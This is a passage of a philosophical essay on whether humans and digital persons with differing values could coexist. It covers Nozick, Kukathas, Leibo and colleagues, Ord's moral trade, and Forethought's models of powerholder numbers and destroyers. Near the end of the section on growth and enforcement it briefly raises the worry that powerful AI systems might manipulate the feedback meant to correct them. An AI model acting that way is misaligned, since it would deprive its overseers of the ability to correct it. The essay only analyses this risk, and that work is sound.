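Rules in the model spread because people choose to follow them, not because anyone votes. Gaus preferred this to politics, where everybody has to live with a single answer and the majority is tempted to impose its own. In a vote, the digital person would have 256 of the 258 votes and would not need to reconcile with anyone. If she and the humans failed to agree, everyone would have to follow her rule instead of each following their own. She would get her favourite outcome without compromise, and the humans could offer her nothing by giving way. This is the most serious difficulty for Gaus's approach in a varied population, because the Reconciliation Game works only if both sides are worse off without an agreement.

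The model also gives each rule a fixed rating, as though an agent could judge how just a rule was without knowing who would live under it. Gaus himself argued that nobody can do this in a very diverse society. He imagined three societies that fully obey the same rule against using religious arguments in politics, but with different effects on how citizens relate to each other. In one, believers withdraw from public life. In another they remain active, and in the third secular citizens become more contemptuous of them. Similarly, a rule that permits copying would be harmless if the digital person made one copy in ten years but disastrous if she made one every hour. The ordinary human could not rate the rule without predicting how often the digital person would copy herself, which even she might not know.

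Finally, agreement on rules is possible only between beings who can hold one another to them. Vallier understands moral relations in Gaus's work as relations between people who can properly resent one another's wrongs and feel guilt for their own. Psychopaths fall outside these relations, and so would a digital person designed without guilt or resentment, even if she kept every rule. Vallier notes that a person's love for a dog is not a moral relation in Gaus's sense either, so the dog affects the outcome only through other people's ratings. If both humans favour rule A because it protects the dog, and the digital person favours rule B, which doesn't, four copies of her are enough to make both humans give up A. The dog would lose its protection, even though both humans would still think A the more just rule.

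## Can separate communities live together without shared values?

The two humans gave up their rule in the last example because everyone in the town had to deal with everyone else. They could instead have taken the dog and founded a village, leaving the digital person in the town with her copies. Each group could then have kept the rules it thought just, and the two groups would have had to agree only on how to treat each other. Some political philosophers have proposed arranging human society in much this way, but they disagree about how much the separate communities would still need to have in common.

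### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a thought experiment about creating a world and everyone in it. Any rational inhabitant may leave for another world that she imagines, and its inhabitants may leave in turn. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that she would rather live in. A world ruled by an absolute monarch would not be stable, because his subjects would all leave for the same world without him. More generally, a stable world contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in a world of their own.

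Competition between communities also affects what each member gets. In an earlier example, the human's help was worth 20 units to the digital person, and the human got 10. If many communities could each gain 20 units by admitting him, one that offered him 10 would lose him to another that offered 15, and the offers would keep rising until they were near 20. So a human who can choose among communities does better than one who must bargain with a single partner. But if he adds nothing to any community, none has a selfish reason to admit him. Nozick allowed that members might give away some of their shares, or all agree on a different rule, such as equal division.

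In the actual world, he proposed a wide range of communities. People could found them, leave them, and join any that would admit them. One of his reasons was close to value pluralism. If good things conflict, each community can strike its own balance between them, and people can choose the community whose balance is closest to the one they prefer. He also doubted that anyone could design the best society in advance, and thought it safer to let people try many and abandon the bad ones. Communities could restrict their members' freedom. One might ban certain books, and another might require everyone who stayed to share all their property.

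Everyone must still accept that nobody may force others into her utopia. Nozick thought this would satisfy people who want their kind of community to exist but don't need everyone to join it, and "missionary" utopians, who hope to persuade everyone to join theirs. "Imperialistic" utopians, who would use force, have to reject the framework. A central authority would prevent invasions, settle disputes and enforce the right to leave, and someone would have to make sure children learned about other ways of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he still believed in 2001 that a society may compel its members only to follow an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against interference.

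That list is short, but it is still a moral view that some minds might not share. It also covers only "rational" beings, by which Nozick meant those with whatever properties give humans their full rights, so it gives the dog no right to leave the village.

### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wanted to require even less. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compared a free society to a sea of many islands, each with its own rules. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, writes that most liberals think freedom to form and leave groups is necessary for a liberal society, whereas Kukathas thinks it is also sufficient. Another review, Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, applies his view to a religious group that keeps women at home. In his view, if the state stopped this, it would make the group's members act against their consciences,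 but women who object may leave.

In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat reply that this does not adequately protect freedom of conscience, which Kukathas most wanted to protect. It could fail a woman with no money, no schooling and no friends outside the group, who may hide her beliefs all her life.

Leaving also requires somewhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right to exclude separately, but the right to exit can be useless if other groups use their right to exclude. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical association that shuns a family because of race and ostracises any white person who refuses to take part. Nobody breaks a liberal rule, yet the result resembles apartheid. Nozick thought a boycott by all landowners would collapse because some of them would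 gain by breaking it. That may be true of humans, but if all the landowners were copies of one digital person, perhaps none would want to break it.

Kukathas (2009), in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, described a still looser arrangement, the Federation of Liberty. Its members may use force only to defend themselves or their property, so they leave other groups alone even if those groups hold people captive or keep slaves. A captive may appoint an agent to rescue him, but agents may not force their way in to find out whether anyone wants rescuing. Under the alternative, the Union of Liberty, every association needs its members' consent, and a single authority decides what liberty requires. Kukathas thought libertarians had to choose between them, and that the Federation was arguably better. Lester objects that Kukathas has no theory of liberty and no coherent account of aggression,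 and so fails to see that the Federation is not libertarian.

The Federation requires its groups to accept only that they must not attack one another. The archipelago also relied on people being free to leave their groups, which matters greatly to anyone who would otherwise be trapped in one.

### Managing conflict

Leibo and colleagues do not assume that rational minds converge. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities keep their own norms, and courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold them together. Unlike the members of Kukathas's Federation, these communities make demands on outsiders all the time. Environmental groups campaign for laws that bind companies with other priorities, and indigenous communities press developers to respect traditional land rights. Leibo and colleagues want institutions that can handle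 these demands peacefully, and they offer four principles for designing AI systems that would fit into such a society.

The first is contextual grounding, which means giving a system information about where it is and whom it is dealing with. A chatbot that receives only the words of a request responds the same way in a library and a casino, so its designers make it bland enough for the library. With information about the place, the time and the user's role, it could suit both. This requires much personal data, and Leibo and colleagues accept that it would need strong privacy protections.

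Community customisation lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society. Comedy writers could allow their assistant to make mildly offensive jokes, while a company could forbid its technical support assistant from making them.

Under continual adaptation, systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. If digital persons came to find the word "spare" insulting when used for a backup, an assistant in their community would learn this from their complaints, without its makers having to train a new version.

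Polycentric governance divides decisions among several overlapping authorities. For example, the company that builds a general model might maintain its basic safeguards, while a clinic sets the model's tone with patients and a regulator forbids it to prescribe drugs.

Leibo and colleagues rely on history and other people's research rather than experiments of their own. This research includes work on foragers who inherit useful techniques without understanding why they work, and behavioural experiments in 15 small-scale societies, which they cite to show how ideas of fairness differ. They also point out that people have many reasons to obey rules they dislike, such as respect for the procedure, self-interest, habit or fear. Their example of fear is the federal enforcement of desegregation in the United States after *Brown v. Board of Education*. But in that case the government overrode the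 values of some communities rather than helping communities with different values to live side by side, and most people now think it was right to do so.

This evidence makes it plausible that humans who disagree deeply can share institutions, although a full assessment would also have to count the civil wars and partitions where they failed to. It is weaker evidence about a population of varied abilities and kinds, because the humans in these examples could usually vote, strike, move away or fight, which gave others a reason to compromise with them.

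### Minds that cannot leave

An essay by Brian Tomasik on his website, Reducing Suffering, is a good test for all these proposals. He imagines the diary of an "em", a software emulation of a human brain, who works in 2121 for a company that rewires other ems to make them more productive. Most of the changes go wrong. One em sends out "horrific screaming signals" while the team studies him for a few minutes of subjective time, and then the team terminates him. The narrator isn't troubled, because he thinks pain matters little compared with technological progress, and he says his fellow ems would agree.

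Suppose the staff form a separate community that they all joined freely, and the rewired brains cannot contact anyone outside. If the screaming brain is still rational in Nozick's sense, he has the same rights as the people who rewired him, and the central authority should free him. Nozick would let a person sell himself into slavery, but not sell anyone else. If the rewiring has left the brain able to suffer but not to reason, the right to leave does not cover him, just as it does not cover the dog.

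The brain clearly lacks the freedom to leave that Kukathas's archipelago relied on, but it is unclear who should make the company release him. Nobody in the Federation may do so. He cannot appoint an agent, and an agent who suspected the truth could not search the building. There would hardly be time to intervene anyway, since at a hundred times human speed, five minutes of experience take three seconds. The Union would forbid the experiment because he never agreed to it. But no new mind agrees to the conditions in which it begins life, so the Union's authority would also have to decide what human parents may do to their babies.

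Leibo and colleagues keep a few widely held prohibitions, such as those on war crimes, but defend them as practical ways of protecting coexistence. The screaming brain cannot protest or strike, so he doesn't threaten coexistence as long as the company keeps its secret. If the villagers found out and objected, there would be a conflict, and a court might side with them. His safety would then depend on whether they cared about him. People whose main aim is to prevent instability have little reason to look for hidden suffering.

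Even if digital minds were free to leave a community, leaving would be harder for them than for humans. A digital mind needs hardware to run on, and whoever provides it must pay for the electricity as long as she lives. If she sends a copy of herself to another community, the copy escapes but the original stays behind. A useful right of exit for digital minds would have to include a host and a guarantee that no version of the person remains captive.

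### Minds that do not want to leave

Nozick noticed that the creator of a world could give its inhabitants an overriding desire to live there, "even though in it they are abject slaves". No other world could attract them, so competition would never improve their treatment. He therefore added to the thought experiment the condition that nobody may design a world if she knows that, as a result, its inhabitants will most want to live in it or will do whatever a certain person tells them.

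He did not think the actual world needed this condition. He noted that in real life, unlike in the thought experiment, we cannot create all the people we would like to live with. He regarded this as a drawback because it makes the ideal community harder to find, but it also prevents others from designing people as willing slaves. Makers of digital persons could create the companions they wanted, so the condition would have to become a law.

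Such a law would be hard to write. Many parents try to bring up children who will love their religion or their country, and few people would forbid that. Perhaps the difference is that upbringing often fails, whereas engineering might not. Nozick's condition also covers only effects the designer knows about, on the grounds that she can't exploit the others. But selection can let her benefit from them anyway. Suppose a company makes a thousand slightly different copies of a worker and keeps the ten most productive. Those ten may be productive partly because they never think about leaving, even if nobody at the company realises it.

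The same thing could happen between communities. Nozick expected bad communities to shrink as people left them. But if communities design their own members, a bad one can survive without improving because its members happen not to want to leave.

When a human knows the alternatives, has the means to leave and decides to stay, others have some reason to think that her life is acceptable to her. This is largely why a right of exit protects people who never use it. But if a mind was built to want to stay, its decision is evidence only of how it was built. If it is content, it is debatable whether anyone has wronged it. If it is in agony and still wants to stay, the right to leave doesn't help it, and outsiders who want to help must appeal to a view about what is bad for it rather than to its choice. Its makers may not share that view.

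### Borders, growth and enforcement

Communities can also harm one another without taking captives. Some harms are fairly easy to recognise. If the water that cools the digital persons' hardware kills the fish in the village's river, both sides can see that the town has damaged something outside it. Other harms depend on what kind of being suffers them. If the villagers shut off a shared power line for an hour of repairs, they miss a hot meal, but fast digital persons lose several days.

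It is harder to decide whether distress counts. The villagers may be unable to sleep after they hear about the screaming brain. Nozick held that people are not harmed merely because they are unhappy about how others live. This view protects unpopular ways of life, but it also means that the villagers can complain only on the brain's behalf. Under Leibo and colleagues' approach, the villagers' distress would at least start a negotiation, but so would the distress of people who lie awake because someone a thousand miles away is copying herself.

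Differences in growth could cause trouble even if every community kept the rules. Suppose the digital persons start with 1 unit of wealth and double it every year, while the villagers start with 99 and stay there. After seven years the digital persons have 128 and can outbid the villagers for land and electricity. Nozick argued that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else acted within their rights. By that standard, villagers who sold their farms one by one and ended up with nowhere to live would mostly have no complaint. But Nozick thought a condition on ownership, taken from Locke, would avoid some of the dangers of a world without public land.

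Leibo and colleagues see more clearly that growth itself can be a threat. They want institutions to keep any single community from becoming dominant enough to endanger the rest. A peaceful community that was growing quickly might reasonably object that it had done nothing wrong, and one that ignored the limit would pull ahead of those that obeyed it. Similarly, in Tomasik's story, some countries try to ban ems, and the countries without a ban quickly overtake them.

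Any limit also needs somebody strong enough to enforce it. Suppose the digital persons have a strength of 40 and three human communities have 20 each. If the humans stay united, their strength of 60 is enough to restrain the digital persons. If the digital persons' strength doubles to 80, even the united humans can't restrain them. An authority stronger than all four communities could, but then everyone would have to worry about the authority. Nozick acknowledged this problem and said he had nothing to add to what others had written about checks and balances.

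He also claimed that his framework was equivalent to a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas denied this, arguing that the taxes needed to fund such a state might destroy communities that produced little surplus, and that anarchy would protect the framework better. His point about taxes is good, since the slow village would have to help pay for policing its fast neighbour. But without a state, the village would have to rely on its allies, who can no longer protect it once the digital persons reach 80.

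Leibo and colleagues recommend dividing power among many authorities, which makes it harder for anyone to capture them all but doesn't increase their combined power. They also consider the worry that powerful AI systems might manipulate the feedback meant to correct them, and answer that people should design feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when attacked. That would certainly help, but they don't explain how to build such mechanisms.

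### Does tolerance need a fixed limit?

Tomasik wrote his em's diary partly to make readers more tolerant. In the first entry, the narrator has fixed 48 bugs in an hour and takes 40 seconds off to explain why the newer ems have given up art, romance and play. The narrator considers these trivial compared with technological progress, much as humans once considered an insect's enjoyment of its food trivial compared with their art. Tomasik suggests that people who got to know such minds might come to value their way of life, as has happened with foreign cultures. He includes the entry about the screaming brain to show the limits of this tolerance. People can enjoy Indian music without tolerating Aztec human sacrifice, and he suggests that a principle against causing excessive suffering may be inviolable in any culture.

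The other proposals have fixed limits too. Nozick forbids violations of rights, and Kukathas's Federation forbids attacks on other groups. A tolerant society can hardly avoid having a limit, so it has to decide what that limit should protect. Limits based on force and consent do little for a mind that somebody built to stay in its community. A limit on suffering would protect both that mind and the dog, who can't consent or use a right to leave.

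One could object that if readers shouldn't judge ems by human tastes, perhaps they shouldn't judge them by human feelings about pain either. The narrator dismisses concern for suffering animals as one of humanity's "silly ethical hangups". Tomasik relies on distinguishing aesthetic preferences, which people should broaden, from moral values, which they should not let drift. The narrator would presumably draw the line elsewhere, and the essay contains no argument that would show him he was wrong.

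Tomasik can reply that a ban on murder doesn't need the agreement of murderers. Still, people who impose a value on others should be able to say why they chose that value and not, say, a love of art. The best answer is probably that agony is nearly always bad from the point of view of the being who feels it, while a life without art may seem bad only to outsiders. This answer applies to the screaming brain whatever his makers believe, but it is less convincing for a mind that feels severe pain and sincerely approves of it.

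The word "excessive" would also need replacing, because the narrator could say that the brain's pain was not excessive given what the company learned from it. A clearer rule would forbid inflicting pain above a certain level for any purpose. Applying it would require an ability to recognise extreme cases, but not the common scale needed to add up welfare. Extreme pain is still difficult to recognise in software, since an engineer could remove the screaming and leave the pain. Inspectors would need to examine how the minds worked as well as what they said, and they would need a right to enter communities that wanted to keep them out, which the Federation could not allow.

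Minds with very different values might accept such a ban for reasons of their own. Any em whom the company might rewire could be the next to scream. The narrator says people keep quiet about the failures to avoid scaring off volunteers, which suggests that a ban would be popular among ems who learned about them. A mind that could not suffer would have no such fear, but it might lose very little by accepting the ban. The narrator is harder to persuade, because his own rewiring is finished and he believes in the work. He also says the company hasn't yet learned how to remove its workers' fear. If it does, even the ems most at risk may stop objecting.

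## Can trade between value systems replace agreement?

Argument probably won't persuade the narrator of the em's diary to stop rewiring brains, but he might stop in exchange for something he wants. If the villagers who lie awake over the screaming brain own land that his company needs for its hardware, they could trade it for an end to the experiments. Both sides would prefer this deal to none, even though they would still disagree about whether the experiments are harmless or monstrous.

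In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants farm animals to suffer less, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. Paul enjoys vegetarian food but doesn't think animals matter. Victoria thinks poverty matters, though less than animal suffering, and gives only about $100 a year to relieve it. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. By changing his diet, Paul directs several hundred dollars a year to people he wants to help, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, without either changing the other's mind.

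### What the parties need

A similar deal could work between different kinds of mind. Suppose the ordinary human hires copies of digital persons for an afternoon and then deletes them, which seems to him like closing a file. The digital person thinks this is killing. She owns a farm where hens live in cages, which seems cruel to him but doesn't trouble her. He could agree to keep the copies running if she opens the cages. If each loses 1 unit by their own standards from the concession they make and gains 10 from the one they receive, both end up 9 units better off.

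The deal would still go through if the hens' freedom were worth 1,000 to him and the copies' survival only 2 to her, so the stakes don't have to be similar. As in other bargains, each party only has to prefer the deal to no deal, and nobody has to compare his units with hers.

People can trade even on an issue where they want opposite things. Ord imagines Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they send the money to Oxfam instead, a charity they both like. If Rebecca thinks her side's campaign is twice as effective as the other side's, the two campaign donations together would be worth a net $500 to her cause. Since Oxfam would get $2,000, she should agree if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.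 This kind of swap requires a cause that both parties value. Two humans can usually find one, but a human and a mind that wanted only to compute prime numbers might not.

A lottery can help when no fixed deal would. Suppose each of two people values working together on her own project at 10, working alone at 4 and joining the other's project at 3. Neither will agree to join the other, but tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 6.5 on average to each.

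Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria could check whether Paul was secretly eating bacon, or he could deposit money that he would lose if she caught him. It is harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, in which case her donations bought her nothing. No contract can settle that, and Paul may not know himself. A digital person could offer better evidence by showing what a copy of her did without hearing about the deal. But others would have to trust that she hadn't made several copies and shown them only the most convenient one.

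The prospect of payment may also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they strongly believed the offers made things worse overall. This seems too optimistic. Once the digital person has filled a barn with caged hens, paying her to release them may be the best thing the human can do for those hens, even though his willingness to pay is the reason they are there. To avoid this, he would have to commit in advance to refusing to pay.

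Moral trade is rare, but it happens. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites let voters in different states swap votes. For example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. In 2012, another site planned to match Republican donations with equal Democratic ones and send both to charity instead, but it closed before any swaps happened, presumably for legal reasons.

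A moral trade is sure to improve the world only by the standards of the parties who make it. The hens and the short-lived copies gain from the deal between the human and the digital person, but they had no say in it. If neither party had cared about them, the deal could just as easily have made them worse off.

### Sharing out the galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what trade could achieve on the largest scale. Forethought researches the consequences of advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one, and doubt that reflection would lead most people to aim for it. People agree about health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a vaccine, but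 once everybody is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want undifferentiated bliss that leaves people with few desires to satisfy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to people walking away from the same starting point. After ten metres everyone is still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart, even if their directions differed only slightly.

People who end up with very different values could still do well by trading. Suppose most people want a comfortable and fairly familiar utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups may even be able to use the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and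 wise. If these beings achieved 90 per cent of what was possible by each standard, both groups would do much better than if they split the resources in half.

Bigger differences in values can make trade easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other, but each probably has more to gain by trading with Claudia, because no act of worship would satisfy both of them. Similarly, a human who wants a quiet valley and a digital person who wants sunlight in space may reach a deal more easily than two digital people who each want the whole solar system for their own copies.

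Trade achieves much less when goals compete for the same resources. The hardest cases involve values that are linear in resources, meaning that doubling the resources always doubles the value. Someone with such values never has enough, so she regards every galaxy that others use as a loss. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), if two such parties have a galaxy each, finding a use for both galaxies that suits them both could at most double what each party gets. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred parties to find a use that was nearly ideal by all their different standards.

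Growing wealth could make these cases more common, because people who have satisfied their other wants will spend their remaining wealth on whatever they can never get enough of. The timing of a bargain therefore matters. Someone might happily give up the distant galaxies today in return for a comfortable life, but want them too once she is comfortable.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and let people negotiate with very little time and effort. This would partly solve the problem of trust, but other obstacles would remain. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the right values, in which case nobody will bargain for what matters most. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values highly, as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. People would still have a reason to worsen one another's disagreement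 points, as the digital person did when she robbed the human before bargaining with him.

### Threats

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could offer to treat her animals better if he pays her, or threaten to mistreat many more animals unless he pays. He might pay in either case. But if she threatens him, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her, whether or not he pays.

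Threats can do great damage even if people rarely carry them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it falls to 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than no future. Successful threats also transfer resources to the people who make them, and people with the right moral views may be less willing than others to make threats.

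A varied population could make the problem worse. Alice needs animals to make her threats, but a digital person might be able to create as many suffering minds as her hardware could run. The human's love for the dog already made him easier to exploit, so caring about more kinds of beings would increase the risk.

Existing laws forbid some threats, but it is hard to say exactly which ones they should forbid. Threatening violence is often a crime, yet Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by saying he will be sad without it. Suppose the digital person says she will create copies who grieve whenever the human eats an egg. She may be threatening him or just telling him her plans for a family. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone, though they admit they have not studied the subject in depth.

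A ban on causing severe pain would remove some of the worst threats. But the members would have to accept and enforce the ban before they could trade safely, so they can't use trade to agree on it. More generally, whether something is an offer or a threat depends on what each side was entitled to beforehand, and people who disagree about justice will also disagree about those entitlements.

### How many people should hold power?

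Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many people should share power over the long-term future if the aim is to make it as good as possible. Its answer comes from simple models that assume powerholders differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen living humans do.

One model, credited to MacAskill, imagines an auction of the universe's resources. Some bidders, called bodhisattvas, want to use as much of the universe as possible for whatever is in fact most valuable. Rivals want just as much of it for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. The remaining bidders are easygoing and care mainly about what happens nearby, so they buy the nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones to the bodhisattvas and rivals. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, equally rich on average, the bodhisattvas get a share B/(B + R) of the distant resources, and the model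 treats this as the share of possible value that the future achieves.

If bodhisattvas occur at rate p and rivals at rate q, a large group can expect a share of p/(p + q). A small group can expect less, because it may contain no bodhisattva. For N people chosen at random, the expected share is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

where the part in square brackets is the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival. If each type makes up one person in 10,000, a group of 100 can expect only 1 per cent of the possible value, while a group of 100,000 can expect about 50 per cent. Enlarging the group further doesn't change the average.

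Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. The author guesses that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those start with the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a rate between one in a million and one in four. If each factor of ten in that range is about equally likely, and rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the group's size adds a similar amount of expected value until the group reaches about a million.

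In another model, nearly everyone in a population wants distant resources for a project of her own. Suppose each member values a unit spent on her own project at 1 and a unit spent on some shared good at m. If all N members move one unit to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains mN, so the deal is worth making only if there are at least 1/m members.

Forethought gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations. Without a deal, they all make copies of themselves. If they all create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much as copies of herself, so she is a thousand times better off by her own standards. One guess in the diversity models is that m could be anywhere from 1 to one in a million, which again favours groups of up to about a million.

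But each person would do better still if the others kept the bargain and she didn't. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign them. If everyone must sign, a single refusal ruins the deal, and if 90 per cent is enough, each person can hope that the others will pay. Someone who could edit her own mind, as a digital person might easily do, might even stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask her for money. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. This is plausible, but it makes trade on this scale depend on a shared government with an agreed way of counting votes.

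*The value of moral diversity* also predicts that powerholders will think better about their values when equals challenge them. Most of this benefit comes from having 10 to 100 powerholders instead of a dictator surrounded by flatterers. A larger group of up to 10,000 may be useful because it is more likely to include someone who would search thoroughly for neglected moral ideas.

Larger groups are also more likely to include a destroyer, someone who would wreck everything and could do it alone. If each member has a chance d of being a destroyer, the chance that a group of N has none is (1 − d)ᴺ. The table adds destroyers to the auction model, assuming that one person in a million is a destroyer, one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, and one in 10,000 is a rival.

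| Powerholders | Expected share of value, ignoring destroyers | Chance of no destroyer | Expected share of value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99.99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 99% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 37% | 18% |

On these numbers, the best size is about 27,000. The author's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. Under that assumption, the author finds that adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm beyond that. The author gives this model less weight than the others because it seems unlikely that anyone could destroy so much without others stopping them. Together, the models suggest an ideal of roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders.

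Even a million people would be only about one in 8,000 of those now alive, and the author does not recommend restricting power to so few. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. The results also depend heavily on rates that nobody can measure. The author's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the models suggest. It is safer to conclude that preventing coups by very small groups is especially important, since going from ten powerholders to 10,000 helps even in the model with destroyers. Members of such a group would probably also be much more alike than random humans, for example if they all worked for one AI company.

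### When the powerholders are not random humans

The outcome in the auction model depends on how many people formed their values separately, which may be far fewer than the number of people. Among 10,000 random humans, the chance of at least one bodhisattva is 63 per cent if the rate is one in 10,000. If the 10,000 are fresh copies of one digital person, the chance is one in 10,000, the same as for her alone. Copying her doesn't raise the chance of a destroyer either. Copies therefore add neither the benefits nor the risks of diversity until their values diverge.

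Adding new kinds of mind would change the rates themselves. Digital persons who wanted to fill the universe with copies of themselves would be rivals. If a tenth of all powerholders were rivals and one in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, the expected share would be about 0.1 per cent, however large the group. Destroyers might also be more common among minds unlike ours. If one member in 10,000 were a destroyer, a group of 10,000 would have only a 37 per cent chance of having none. But minds that were happy to live in empty space might have little interest in planets, which would create more opportunities to trade with those who wanted them.

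Shared goods would probably become harder to fund. A good that each supporter values at a thousandth of its cost needs a thousand supporters, so a population of a million won't fund it if only 500 care about it. People may also prefer to cooperate with others like themselves. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a good for all humanity. She would rather cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists than with all ten billion people, because 100 × 1 billion is more than 1 × 10 billion. Digital persons could similarly prefer goods that only digital persons value. If everyone's values differed completely, there would be no shared goods to fund, though pairs could still exchange favours.

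The auction model also takes one person's point of view. *The value of moral diversity* defines the correct moral system as the one its author would endorse on reflection. A digital person could apply the same definition to herself and regard the paper's bodhisattvas as her rivals. She and the author might agree that power should be widely shared, because a larger group is more likely to include people on either side. But they would disagree about whom to admit, since a larger share of resources for one side would mean a smaller share for the other. The argument from shared goods avoids this problem because everyone who joins the deal gains by her own standards.

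MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to think that the difference between humans and other minds matters less than it seems. If the best future is a very narrow target, our common human psychology is too weak to lead us all to it. Either something else, such as the nature of good experiences, leads very different minds to the same values, or even humans will end up with very different values. They find it less plausible that humans would agree with one another but not with AIs or aliens. Their argument may be right about ideal futures, but the town's members mainly need to avoid starvation, deletion and agony. That is a much easier target, and a common psychology could help them a good deal with it.

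### Is diversity good in itself?

The arguments so far value moral diversity for its results. In a further argument of this kind, Nguyen and Bailey (2025) suggest in *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"* that a society may achieve more if it has both fierce campaigners for justice and people who are kind and sympathetic.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel (2026) responds that moral diversity is also good for its own sake. He asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. Most people would hope that it has life, including the equivalents of reefs, beetles and foxes as well as microbes, and that some of its inhabitants make art, tell jokes and wonder about the stars. He then asks whether we would want these inhabitants to share all the same opinions and values. He expects us to prefer diversity here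 too, although it has no benefits for us.

He gives two reasons for not treating ethics as an exception. Many moral questions have no single best answer, so there is often nothing everyone ought to agree on. And moral values are hard to separate from the rest of a person's life, because a farmer, an athlete and a civil rights lawyer will naturally care about different things.

If Schwitzgebel is right, a new outlook may be worth having even when it makes no difference to how the universe's resources are used, and it would be a loss if all minds reasoned their way to the same values, as Parfit hoped they would. A reader of the essay objects that this seems wrong when a question has one correct answer. If it is wrong to divert the trolley in the trolley problem, it is hard to see how some people diverting it could make the world better. Schwitzgebel can reply that the trolley problem may have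 no best answer, but this defends diversity only on questions of that kind.

The example of the planet also combines varied lives with varied values. People who all cared equally about knowledge, friendship and sport could still become professors, farmers and athletes. A fairer test would compare two planets with equally varied lives, one where everyone condemns torture and one where some people approve of it. Few of us would hope for the second planet. Schwitzgebel would probably agree, since he excludes Nazis and hopes that the planet's inhabitants don't commit genocide. He seems to value moral diversity only within limits, and we can't learn from the example where those limits are.

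It also doesn't establish how much diversity is worth compared with other things. Suppose we could add a new kind of mind to the planet, but it would spend its whole life in agony. The planet would be more diverse, but hardly anyone would think that was a good enough reason to create such a mind.
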